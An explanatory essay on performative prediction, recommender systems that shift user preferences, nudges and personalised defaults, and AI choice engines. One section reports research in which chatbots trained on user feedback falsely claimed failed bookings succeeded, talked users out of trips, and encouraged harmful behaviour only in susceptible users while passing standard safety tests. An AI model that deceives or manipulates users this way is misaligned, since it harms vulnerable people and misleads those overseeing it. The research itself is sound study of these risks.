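In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant may default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. (Buchanan and Brock used the word differently, for acts such as signing an advance directive.)

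Developers usually look for the model with the lowest error on a fixed set of data. When predictions are performative, the data depend on which model is in use, so "lowest error" can mean two things:

- A *stable* predictor has the lowest error on the data that it produces itself. Retraining it on those data gives back the same predictor.
- An *optimal* predictor has the lowest error when one judges every candidate on the data that it would produce.

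If θ stands for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result from using it, then

θ(stable) = the θ with the lowest error on D(θ(stable))

θ(optimal) = the θ with the lowest error on D(θ).

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to travellers. Suppose an app shows people the chance that they will take the morning flight, and a higher forecast makes them more likely to take it. If the app shows 50%, 70% of them fly in the morning, and each 4-point increase in the forecast raises that share by 1 point.

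| Forecaster | Forecast shown | Share who then fly in the morning | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 77% | 77% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The error is the squared difference between the forecast and what each person did, where a morning flight counts as 1 and anything else counts as 0.

A company will reach the stable forecast just by retraining repeatedly. If it starts by showing 70%, it will see 75% of people fly in the morning. It will then raise the forecast to 75%, see about 76%, and eventually settle just below 77%. Its forecasts then match the outcomes, so comparing them would reveal no error, even though seven more people in every hundred now fly in the morning than when the app showed 50%.

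The company has to exaggerate to get a lower error. A forecast of 90% is ten points too high, but it makes travellers behave more alike, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. "Optimal" here refers only to the forecaster's error, not to whether the travellers are better off on the morning flight.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable predictor if people's behaviour doesn't respond too strongly to the model and the error measure is well behaved. They also prove that the stable and optimal predictors are close together under similar conditions. A later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), also treats the stable predictor as a good approximation of the optimal one under certain assumptions. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that the two can be far apart, and presents methods that aim directly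 for the optimal one. In the flight example, such a method would find the exaggerated forecast.

The original framework also assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same data, so it does not cover the traveller who slowly gets used to early starts.

### Why long-run engagement can reward changing people

Training a recommender only to get the next click doesn't reward it for changing people in ways that bring more clicks later. But developers have increasingly trained recommenders for engagement over longer periods. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explain how these systems can gain from an *induced preference shift*, a change that a system causes in what people want by predicting or serving them. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, because more content exists for them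 or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. People whose choices are less random are also easier to please, because the recommender fills fewer places on the screen with items they won't choose.

Suppose a user with broad interests clicks on 5 of every 10 items, while a football fanatic clicks on 8 of 10. A recommender can turn the first into the second by showing 20 items about football, of which the user clicks on only 4. That is 6 fewer clicks than usual, so a system trained on the next click would avoid showing them. Over 1,000 items, though, including those 20, the user would click 788 times instead of 500. Nobody at the company has to intend to change the user's interests, because training strengthens whatever led to more clicks.

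Krueger and colleagues found that such an incentive can be present but have no effect until someone changes the training method. They built very simple tests in which a program could do better later by giving a worse answer now. Programs with ordinary training did not exploit this opportunity, as the researchers wanted. The researchers then added an outer layer of training, which ran many copies of the program at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. When there were many copies, the programs often did exploit the opportunity, although their goal had not changed. A copy that happened to make its later tasks easier scored well, so it was more likely to be kept.

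The researchers also tried the outer layer on a toy news recommender. Its simulated users became more interested in any topic it showed them, and they visited more or less often depending on how much they liked the top article. With the outer layer, the recommender became accurate sooner, and its users' interests changed faster and further. The audience usually ended up as a single type of user. The researchers had built these reactions into the users, so the experiment shows how a training method can exploit influence over people, but not how much influence real recommenders have.

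A possible remedy was to keep moving the copies between groups of users, so that no copy benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

Carroll and colleagues also used simulated users. They compared a recommender trained for the next click with one trained for long-run engagement, then added a penalty for changing users' tastes. To measure the changes, they estimated how much users would have valued the same items if they had kept their original tastes, and if their tastes had developed under random recommendations. Random recommendations served as a rough substitute for having no recommender.

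| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the next click | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for the long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement, but with items its users would not originally have wanted. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, but a company that sells advertising might disagree.

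They also showed that a company could estimate such shifts before release by training a model of its users on old records and testing the new recommender on that model. The estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the worst one, whose combined score on the three measures was estimated at 7.17 but was actually 3.36.

Carroll and colleagues chose a simulation in which users with certain tastes were more predictable, so that a recommender optimized for long-run results could perform better by pushing people towards those tastes. They acknowledge that not all real settings are like this.

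### Which of a person's preferences to serve

Penalizing every change of taste would also penalize a language app that gave someone a love of Italian novels. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines whether any general rule could separate good influence from bad. The paper is theoretical and involves no real or simulated users.

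In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob hates the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores +100. If a system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, which is roughly what a recommender trained on long-run clicks does, the total is positive from the third exposure onwards.

The system could instead go by Bob's initial preferences. It would then leave him alone, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would try to keep him one even if he later had doubts. Asking Bob again from time to time doesn't necessarily help, because once he has changed he will ask for more conspiracy theories. A system that learns from people's departures from its forecasts has the same difficulty. A traveller whose tastes have shifted towards the forecast stops departing from it because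 he now prefers what it predicts, whereas a flattered user may have stopped objecting without changing his preferences.

Making the system short-sighted is not enough either. Clickbait gets the next click but erodes people's trust in the recommendations, and only a system that looks further ahead can take that loss of trust into account.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, and each one either permits influence that seems wrong or forbids too much. The most cautious rule requires every version of the person to find the result at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets that requirement. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same ratings could describe a different case, in which most people would welcome the influence. Somebody therefore has to judge on grounds other than the ratings whether a system has corrupted someone or educated them.

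### What deployed recommenders do to real people

The best recent field evidence comes from the social network X. In 2023, its users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to one of these feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They then surveyed the 4,965 who finished.

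Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Of those who switched, 25.2% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Switching did not significantly change party allegiance or *affective polarization*, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one.

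Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts the algorithm had led people to follow. It promoted conservative content, and people who switched to it were more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7% compared with 8.0%). People who follow an account because of the algorithm still see its posts after they switch to a chronological feed.

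Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election took the algorithm away from users and found no effect on their political attitudes. The users had already lived with the algorithm for years, so it may have been too late to undo its effects.

The result on X depends on about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed. Only a minority of users choose that feed, so these people may differ from the rest. The result also shows that people's opinions moved towards what the feed contained, which is ordinary persuasion and could have happened without any benefit to the algorithm's performance.

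A large experiment on video recommendations found no such shift. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a YouTube-like site and ran four studies with 8,883 people. In three of the studies, participants watched a first video and then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations. Some people got three recommendations on the same political side as the video they had just watched, while others got two from each side. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and for how long, but had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. Sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so the studies can't rule out slower effects, or effects on a small number of susceptible people.

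*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer test, in which a browser extension rearranged people's Facebook, X and Reddit feeds for six months around the 2024 American election. Some of the 9,386 participants kept their normal feeds, while the rest got one of five alternatives designed mainly to reduce hostility between parties or add reliable news. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations, or 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth towards the parties. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X.

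The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people could still see the normal feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform making the change itself would have more effect. Even so, six months of different feeds changed one attitude slightly and left several others unchanged.

People's behaviour can change lastingly because a recommender has changed, even if what they want has not. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and rearranged their feeds, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The paper attributes this at least partly to changes in the recommender, which may have discovered interests that people already had. Someone who looked only at clicks could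 easily have mistaken the recommender's change for a change in the users.

These field experiments measured attitudes and engagement, but not whether people became easier to predict. They are good evidence that feeds can slightly change some opinions. The evidence that a recommender will learn to make people easier to predict still comes from simulated users.

### Chatbots that single out susceptible users

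A chatbot can tailor its influence to each user more closely than a feed can, because it reads what the user writes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models to get a thumbs-up from simulated users in four kinds of conversation.

In one of these, a user asked a booking assistant for a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give bad feedback if the chatbot admitted the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking if they were sure they wanted to go to New York in this weather. This avoids complaints because a user who no longer wants to fly won't mind not having a ticket.

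In another kind of conversation, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. The researchers made 2% of the users gullible or dependent. These users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, while the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to use background details to tell the two groups apart, and it encouraged only the first. It could still do so when the details didn't describe anyone as gullible.

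Such behaviour is hard to find. If 2% of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users.

The attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data, did little to change the behaviour but improved scores on the safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from lying about tickets, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

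Language models played all the users, and the researchers decided which of them would reward harm. The chatbots were also small by current standards, with 8 to 27 billion parameters in the main checks. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument holds even if only a small minority of real users give feedback like this. A small minority probably does, but the experiments can't show how large it is or how easily a chatbot could recognise its members from real messages.

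### A sure dollar and an AI that predicted nothing

A forecast may also change what people do when they know only that someone has made it. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this in four studies with 1,305 people, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory.

Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants knew that the contents were already fixed but didn't know the prediction.

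Whatever is in Box B, taking both boxes pays $1 more. However, a participant who thinks the AI can foresee their choice may reason that people who take only Box B usually find it full, and so forgo the guaranteed dollar. The first two studies compared the AI with a random device that filled the box. The third used three imaginary situations, including whether to turn down a job interview because another employer might have predicted that the applicant would attend.

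| Study | People | Who or what made the prediction | Share who gave up the sure gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | AI | 41.0% |
| | | Random wheel | 26.0% |
| 2 | 601 | AI, without a chat | 45.0% |
| | | AI, after a chat | 42.0% |
| | | Random device, both versions | 15.3% |
| 3 | 303 | AI | 26.7% |
| | | Human expert | 36.6% |
| | | No prediction | 10.6% |

The chat in the second study was an eight-turn conversation in which a language model asked about the participant's attitudes to risk and, at the end, implied that it knew what the participant would do. The chat made no significant difference.

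Across the first two studies, being told that an AI had made a prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70), which would turn a 20% chance into about 46%. This cost participants between 10.7% (if Box B was always full) and 42.9% (if it was always empty) of what they would have earned by always taking both boxes.

Naito and Shirado conclude that over 40% of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour, but some of the evidence fits this less well. People who took only Box B didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than people who took both boxes. The average rating was about 62%. With these payoffs, even someone who treats their own choice as evidence of the prediction should leave Box A only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. At 62%, taking both boxes would pay $2.14 on average, compared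 with $1.86 for Box B alone. Some participants also said they had tried to outwit the AI by doing the opposite of what it would expect. The effect was larger with human experts, so it isn't specific to AI.

In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and learned the result after each. For 100 of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the other 101, that they would take both. The overall accuracy of these fixed predictions rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last.

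Nearly all of the rise came from the group for whom the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. In that group Box B was always empty, so anyone who took only Box B earned nothing. By the last round, only 30.6% still took Box B alone. In the other group Box B was always full, and people's choices hardly changed.

The prediction became more accurate because it determined the payoffs, and people adapted to the payoffs. They may not have needed to trust the AI to do this. People would probably also learn to take the dollar if a random device kept leaving Box B empty, though the study didn't test this. Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy didn't rise either. Adapting worked against the effect from the earlier studies, because people who had been leaving the dollar behind began to take it. The 30.6% who still left it were twice the share who did so in the random condition of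 the second study, which suggests that some of the effect survived, but people in that study had played only once.

No program in any of the four studies predicted a participant's choice. The studies therefore show that just claiming to have made a prediction can change what people do, and that a forecaster's accuracy can rise even if the forecaster hasn't improved. They don't show how people would respond to an AI that could actually predict them. If the AI were right 90% of the time, people who took only Box B would earn $2.70 on average and people who took both boxes would earn $1.30, so leaving the dollar might no longer look like a mistake. The studies also don't show that anyone's preferences changed, since participants rarely said they chose an option because they liked it better.

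### Leaving the click to the user

After a recommender has changed its users, they still choose what to click. If the travel assistant lists the 9 a.m. flight first and 10 of 100 travellers choose the train instead, the company has a record of ten people who didn't follow its recommendation. The list may have influenced the other 90, but anyone who dislikes the flight can still choose something else.

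If the assistant books the 9 a.m. flight for all 100 travellers, its forecast brings about its own outcome, which is an extreme case of performative prediction. Unless someone cancels, all 100 records show that flight, so most of the feedback is censored, rather than biased as it would be with a recommendation. A company that counted those bookings as choices would find its forecasts 100% accurate whatever the travellers wanted.

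Recommending can still do harm. It may well change what people want more than preempting does, because people watch the videos, read the posts and keep following the accounts. A traveller may like trains as much as before even after a system has booked them a flight. The field experiments on feeds can't settle which changes people more, because users chose what to click in all of them.

Researchers can study a recommender's influence by changing the feed for some of its users, as Gauthier and colleagues did. To find out how preempting choices has affected travellers, the travel company would have to let some of them choose for themselves again. If it waited a year to do this, it might have the same problem as the experiments that switched feed algorithms off, because the travellers could have grown so used to the 9 a.m. flight that they kept choosing it.

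## Nudges, defaults and personalised choice engines

A *default* takes effect unless the person objects. It falls between a recommendation, which does nothing until someone accepts it, and a preemptive booking, which takes effect whether or not the traveller would have agreed. If the travel assistant puts the 9 a.m. flight in the traveller's basket and buys it at midnight, the traveller can still choose the train, but has to remove the flight before then.

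Defaults are the best-known kind of nudge. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the word for any feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes what people do, without ruling out an option or changing incentives much. A nudge must also be easy to avoid. For example, a canteen can nudge its customers by moving the salads to the front, but not by ceasing to sell chips. Sunstein adds in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves".

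### Why defaults stick

*Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules* (Sunstein, 2012) describes an unplanned experiment on drivers in two American states. New Jersey's standard car insurance was cheap and left out the full right to sue after an accident, which drivers could add for a higher premium. Pennsylvania's standard policy included the right, and drivers could give it up to pay less. About 20% of New Jersey's drivers had the full right to sue, compared with 75% of Pennsylvania's. The two states differ in other ways, but experiments also found that people valued the right much more when it was part of the default.

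Sunstein gives three reasons why people keep defaults. The first is inertia, which affects people even when switching is as easy as pressing a button on a remote control. When a television programme's audience grows by 10%, the audience of the next programme on the same channel grows by 2% to 3%. Second, people tend to assume that somebody chose the default for a good reason. Third, the default determines what feels like a loss. Sunstein asked roughly 150 law students to imagine a job paying $120,000. The median student would pay $6,000 for two extra weeks of holiday in the half who could buy them, but wanted $13,000 to give them up in the half who had them by default.

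Defaults fail when people already know what they want. About 80% of American women who marry change their surnames, although the legal default is to keep them. A British savings plan set the default contribution at an unusually high 12% of pay, and after a year only about a quarter of employees were still paying it. Companies can also talk people out of a default. Since 2010, American banks have needed a customer's agreement before charging certain overdraft fees, and many customers agreed after the banks campaigned for it. Next to the box for accepting the fees, one bank described this choice as keeping the account "working the same".

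Researchers disagree about how well nudges work in general. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 67th. Maier and colleagues then reanalysed the data to correct for publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often. Their estimate was 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14, which would move the same person to about the 52nd percentile. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, cites this result against the idea that a designer can change any choice by rewording it.

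The corrected average combines defaults with reminders, labels and redesigned letters, so it doesn't show that defaults are weak. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied a lot, so some nudges may work well even if the typical one does almost nothing. The gap of 55 percentage points between two states in the insurance case is hard to attribute to publication bias. But the case is famous partly because the gap was so large, so it's a poor guide to how much effect a new default will have.

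### A default for one person

A single default suits some people and not others. One remedy is to make everyone choose, but this takes time, and people choose badly when the choice is technical. In many areas, Sunstein prefers a personalised default, based on a person's own past choices or those of similar people. A website could set such defaults for seats, insurance or privacy settings, and could in principle change them every hour.

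In 2017, the legal scholar Karen Yeung used the term *hypernudge* for a nudge that arranges a person's options using data about them, then rearranges those options according to how they respond. The same responses also improve the model used on everybody else. A printed form, by contrast, steers everyone in the same way until somebody reprints it. Yeung worries that hypernudges are both powerful and hard to notice.

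It is also a nudge that few people will find worth rejecting. Suppose five employees would choose to save 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 7% of their pay, and each would change a default only if it was more than 2 percentage points off. If the pension provider sets a single default of 12%, all five opt out, and the provider learns that its default was bad. Now suppose the provider earns a fee on every pound saved, and sets each employee's default 1.5 points above the rate its model correctly predicts they want. Nobody opts out, and on a salary of £30,000 each employee saves £450 a year more than they would have chosen to.

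The provider could have learned the 2-point margin from the employees' past departures, which show both what people want and how far a default can stray from it before they complain. Fitting defaults this way makes opt-out rates an unreliable measure of how good the defaults are. Sunstein suggests that if 2% of people opt out of one default and 50% opt out of another, the first is probably better. That is reasonable for a single default that nobody has fitted to the people concerned. But when a company has fitted a default to each person's departures, a low opt-out rate may only mean that it has stayed within everyone's tolerance.

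The five employees could still compare their numbers, but all five would be different, with no obvious pattern. Koralus thinks this makes personalised nudges hard for the public to hold to account. If one person sees warnings about sugar and a neighbour doesn't, they have no shared experience to argue about. At the extreme, everyone might get only a general notice that their AI may contain nudges, which would help them about as little as a cookie banner does.

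*Sunstein talks personal data sharing* (The Dartmouth, 2014) reports a lecture in which Sunstein called personalised defaults "the wave of the future" but warned that people may not develop their preferences if their first settings limit what they come across. For example, someone whose bookshop always shows them thrillers first, because they bought thrillers last year, may never find out that they like poetry.

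### Goods that arrive before the order

*Predictive shopping* extends the personalised default. A seller preempts a customer's purchase by predicting what they will buy, sending it and charging them for it. The customer can return anything unwanted.

*Choosing Not to Choose* (Sunstein, 2014) makes the main argument in favour. It argues that many people would rather not make certain choices, and that an institution that forces them to choose is paternalistic, even if it does so in the name of freedom. On this view, a shop that lets customers sign up for predictive shopping respects what they want.

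When Sunstein surveyed people, most did not want a bookseller to send and charge them for books they had not yet ordered. The question was hypothetical, and people often come to like services they expected to hate. But books are hard to sell this way, because many people enjoy choosing them and because someone who has just read six novels by one author may want a seventh or may be sick of them. Soap is an easier case, since it runs out at a steady rate and few people enjoy buying it.

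Refusing a book also takes more effort with predictive shopping than in an ordinary shop, because the customer has to repackage it and post it back instead of just not buying it. A customer who keeps a £9 book because returning it isn't worth a trip to the post office will look like one who wanted it in the seller's data.

### Choice engines

In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) argues for a more ambitious use of AI. He starts from evidence that nudges can work on average but fail to help the people they are meant for. Calorie labels and graphic warnings on sugary drinks seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on people without it. The average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 not to see the drink warnings. Some people would pay to stop receiving reports on their home energy use, although these reports save the average household money.

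His answer is a *choice engine*, a system that asks people about themselves and what they want, then recommends one or more options. It could leave people alone if they don't need help. A mild pension engine might only list suitable plans. A stronger one might ask "are you sure?" and require extra clicks before someone can pick a high-fee plan, and the strongest would forbid that plan or make it very hard to get.

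Sunstein wants these engines to identify what people would choose if they were well informed and free of biases, such as giving too little weight to the future. The travel assistant, by contrast, tries to predict what the traveller will choose. Sunstein cites a study of car buyers who treated a dollar of future fuel costs as equivalent to only 16 to 39 cents of the car's price. A system trained to predict these buyers' choices would recommend cheap cars that burn a lot of fuel. A choice engine would point out the fuel costs and might rank a more expensive car first.

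The two systems also handle unpredicted choices differently. The travel assistant stores the noon train as the right answer, whereas a choice engine has to classify that choice as a preference to respect or a mistake to correct. If it classifies a preference as a mistake, it will keep correcting the traveller for wanting something it didn't predict.

In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) defends choice engines as a way to promote freedom. He draws on John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who argued that people should be free to choose partly because they know their own circumstances better than any official does. An engine can fill gaps in that knowledge and correct for biases while leaving the choice with the person, and personalisation lets it account for differences in what people care about. Sunstein thinks illiberal AI already exists, and he warns that badly informed or self-interested companies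 may use choice engines to exploit people, which he says the law has to guard against.

### Practice, drift and Socratic questions

The Cosmos Institute essay *Brave New Nudge*, by Brendan McCord, replies that the danger is greatest if choice engines work as intended. It accepts that Mill thought people know their own affairs best, but Mill also thought that people develop judgement by using it, as they do muscles. Someone who accepts an engine's advice about one car loses little, but after ten years of accepting its advice on every important decision, they may still have all the same options and no longer be able to judge between them.

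The essay also considers who decides what counts as a bias. If the engine does, its standard gradually replaces the person's, which the essay calls "constitutional drift". The engine helps make the person's choices, and those choices shape their later preferences, so in time they want what it recommends. Better advice worsens the drift because it gives people more reason to defer and less practice at deciding.

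There is little evidence so far that relying on choice engines makes people worse at choosing. The Cosmos Institute essay cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who used ChatGPT did 48% better on practice problems and 17% worse on a later exam without it. This is good evidence that people can lose practice at a skill they are supposed to be learning, but buying a refrigerator is hardly a skill of that kind. Nobody has followed users of choice engines for ten years. The argument is stronger for choosing a career, because much of the task is working out what one cares about.

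Koralus also worries that people could lose the ability to adapt, and gives pensions as an example. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could count on a pension based on their final salary, so they didn't have to plan. When that changed, people who had never needed to plan were badly prepared. Automatic enrolment in an index fund may suit the present economy, but it could leave people just as unprepared for the next change. A designer should therefore ask how a default affects people's ability to respond when it no longer works well.

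Koralus also asks whom the system acts for. A health agency can put a gruesome picture on a can of soda, but few people would pay for a personal assistant that showed them one. Many existing nudges would therefore make sense in an AI system only if someone other than the user controlled it.

As an alternative, Koralus proposes an assistant modelled on a good philosophy tutor, who tests a student's opinion with questions but doesn't try to win the student over. In one example, a hurried diner on a delivery app usually orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would order the same after long thought. A banner showing what is popular today could make them fear missing out and order something they wouldn't choose on reflection. Although the banner adds information and removes no options, it makes the choice less the diner's own. A better assistant would raise only considerations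 that help the diner reach a decision they would stand by.

Asking questions still steers people to some extent, because someone has to pick the questions, and Koralus accepts that a tutor's own views guide which ones come up. The advantage is that the person can see each question and answer it differently. Questioning also takes time, and few people want it for minor choices such as which soap to buy.

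Sunstein can say a good deal in reply. Not having a default isn't a neutral position. An employer can enrol people unless they opt out, leave them out unless they opt in, or make them answer before they go any further, and each of these does something to them. Koralus objects that Sunstein stretches the idea of "choice architecture" until it includes a sunny day, and that a government has to distinguish between what it does and what it merely leaves alone. But Koralus agrees that people can't attend to every choice. Sunstein also quotes the economist Esther Duflo, who points out that richer people have many decisions taken for them, such as whether their water is safe, and are usually better off for it. (The water example is an illustration of the point, not part of the quotation.)

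In his 2012 draft, Sunstein acknowledges that personalised defaults don't help people learn and that making them choose is better in that respect. He could therefore propose that a choice engine limit its help where practice matters, or let people decide how much help they want.

He has more trouble saying who should define a bias. His test is whether people are better off by their own judgement, but after ten years of advice the engine may have partly shaped that judgement, just as a recommender may have shaped the tastes it serves. In both cases, measuring the change wouldn't settle whether it was an education or a loss.

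### When disagreeing has a price

A default is harder to refuse when the person refusing it could be blamed for a bad outcome. If a judge releases a defendant against a program's advice and the defendant then commits a crime, the judge will look worse than if the program had given no advice. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this effect mathematically.

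Let *a* be the harm of jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, and *b* the harm of releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear in court. A judge who cares only about these harms will release the defendant if the probability of trouble is no higher than *a* / (*a* + *b*). Now suppose the program has recommended jail, and the judge expects extra blame, *d*, if a release goes wrong. The limit becomes

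*a* / (*a* + *b* + *d*).

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 3, the limit without blame is 25%. With blame, if *d* is 5, it drops to about 11%. Suppose a judge puts a defendant's risk at 20% after accounting for the information in the program's advice. That is below 25%, so by the judge's own weighing of the harms, the defendant should go free. But it is above 11%, so the judge jails them, and the decision is recorded as agreement with the program.

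One can count such cases in McLaughlin and Spiess's simplest example. The judge and the program each know one number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the defendant causes trouble if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The program recommends jail if its number is above one half. With the values above, 1,000 recommendations to jail turn out like this:

| | No extra blame | Extra blame |
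|---|---|---|
| Judge follows the program | 875 | 944 |
| Judge departs from it | 125 | 56 |

More than half of the departures disappear, although the judges' assessments of the defendants are the same. The judges jail 69 more people, about 57 of whom would have caused no trouble. A company that retrained its program on these decisions would overestimate how many people judges want to jail.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can reduce the influence of the judge's private information so much that giving none would be better. They suggest that the program less often make the recommendation the judge fears contradicting, or give none when it is least sure. In the second case, the judge can infer that the case is borderline and has no advice to contradict. Their model can't establish how much blame real judges expect, but they cite work by Albright that found recommendations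 change how judges weigh risks.

Ordinary defaults exaggerate agreement too, at least partly because objecting takes effort. Sunstein reports that 99.9% of Austrians count as consenting organ donors, compared with about 12% of Germans, because Austrians have to opt out and Germans have to opt in. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many people want to donate. When the traveller lets the 9 a.m. flight go through at midnight, the assistant learns only that they didn't mind it enough to object. It would have learned more by asking.

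### Enrolment and rebalancing

A nudge and a preemptive action can start from the same forecast. They can be compared by who sets the aim, whether the other option remains available, whether the person notices, and whether refusing is easy and leaves a record. Pensions provide an example of each.

Suppose an employer automatically enrolled a woman in a pension, which now holds £60,000 in shares and £40,000 in bonds. Share prices have just fallen sharply. Her pension provider's program predicts that she will panic when she sees the news and move £20,000 from shares to bonds, so it makes the trade before she logs in. Ordinary automatic rebalancing is different because it maintains a mix of shares and bonds that the saver has already chosen.

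| | Automatic enrolment | Rebalancing on a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aim? | The employer, with one policy for all staff | The provider, which decided to copy what she would do |
| Does the other option stay open? | Yes, she can leave the plan | Only in part, since she may have to buy the shares back at a higher price |
| Does she notice? | Probably, from a letter and her payslip | Perhaps not until the next statement |
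| Is refusing cheap and recorded? | Yes, if it takes one form, which the employer can count | No, she can only place a new order, which looks like a fresh decision |

What the program does depends on the aim its provider chose. If the forecast is right, a program that copies her would sell the shares, while one designed to protect her from panic would use the same data and forecast to keep them. The data can't settle which the program should do, so someone at the provider had to decide whether to treat her panic as an instruction or an error. In *The autonomous choice architect*, Mills (2022) argues that responsibility for such systems stays with the people who program them.

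Rising prices can make an automated sale of shares hard to undo. If a program sells an investor's shares for £20,000 and the price rises by 10% before she logs in, she needs £22,000 to buy them back. She still has the legal right to own the shares, but she can no longer make the decision she would have faced on the day of the sale. Enrolment in a pension plan is much easier to undo in the first month, because little money has moved.

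Automatic enrolment does well in this comparison partly because it is a good nudge. Some nudges do badly on every point. Sunstein describes companies that give customers something free, such as a hotel room, and enrol them in a $15-a-month programme with little or no mention of it. The company sets the aim for its own benefit, and many customers notice only after paying for months. Even if customers can cancel at any time, the arrangement is not much better than an unauthorised charge.

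The pension provider could also move its rebalancing closer to a nudge by messaging the saver a day before the sale and letting her stop it with one tap. If she stopped it, the provider would learn that its forecast was wrong. Prices might fall further during that day, which is the provider's best reason for selling without asking her first. The provider would also have to decide what to do if she didn't answer. If it sold the shares and recorded her silence as agreement, its forecast would look correct even if she had never seen the message.

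## Keeping disagreement as a signal

The pension provider could leave some decisions to its savers and record what they do, rather than treating their silence as agreement. Every way of doing this has a drawback, often that it takes up some of the time the system was supposed to save.

### Stopping before the surprising word

A system can do the predictable part of a task and leave the rest to the person. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tried this with coding assistants. Their complaint about existing assistants is that they suggest a large block of code, the programmer accepts it, and the programmer then has to repair the one part that rested on a wrong assumption. Their method, Empower, trains an assistant to stop before it gets that far:

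1. Take a finished text and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate how probable each following word is, given the words before it.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, one word at a time, until the product falls below a limit.
4. Train the assistant to write the words that come before that point, and no more.

The limit is easier to handle as a threshold on *surprise*, the negative base-2 logarithm of the product, in bits. A product of 50% is 1 bit of surprise, and 25% is 2 bits.

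In an invented example with an email instead of code, someone has typed "Thank you for inviting me to speak at your", and the finished email continues "conference. I can't".

| Next word | Its probability | Product so far | Surprise so far, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| conference | 90% | 90% | 0.15 |
| (full stop) | 97% | 87% | 0.20 |
| I | 94% | 82% | 0.29 |
| can't | 15% | 12% | 3.02 |

With a threshold of 0.32 bits, which Ellis and colleagues used in their simulations, the assistant learns to stop writing after "I". The person then decides whether to accept the invitation.

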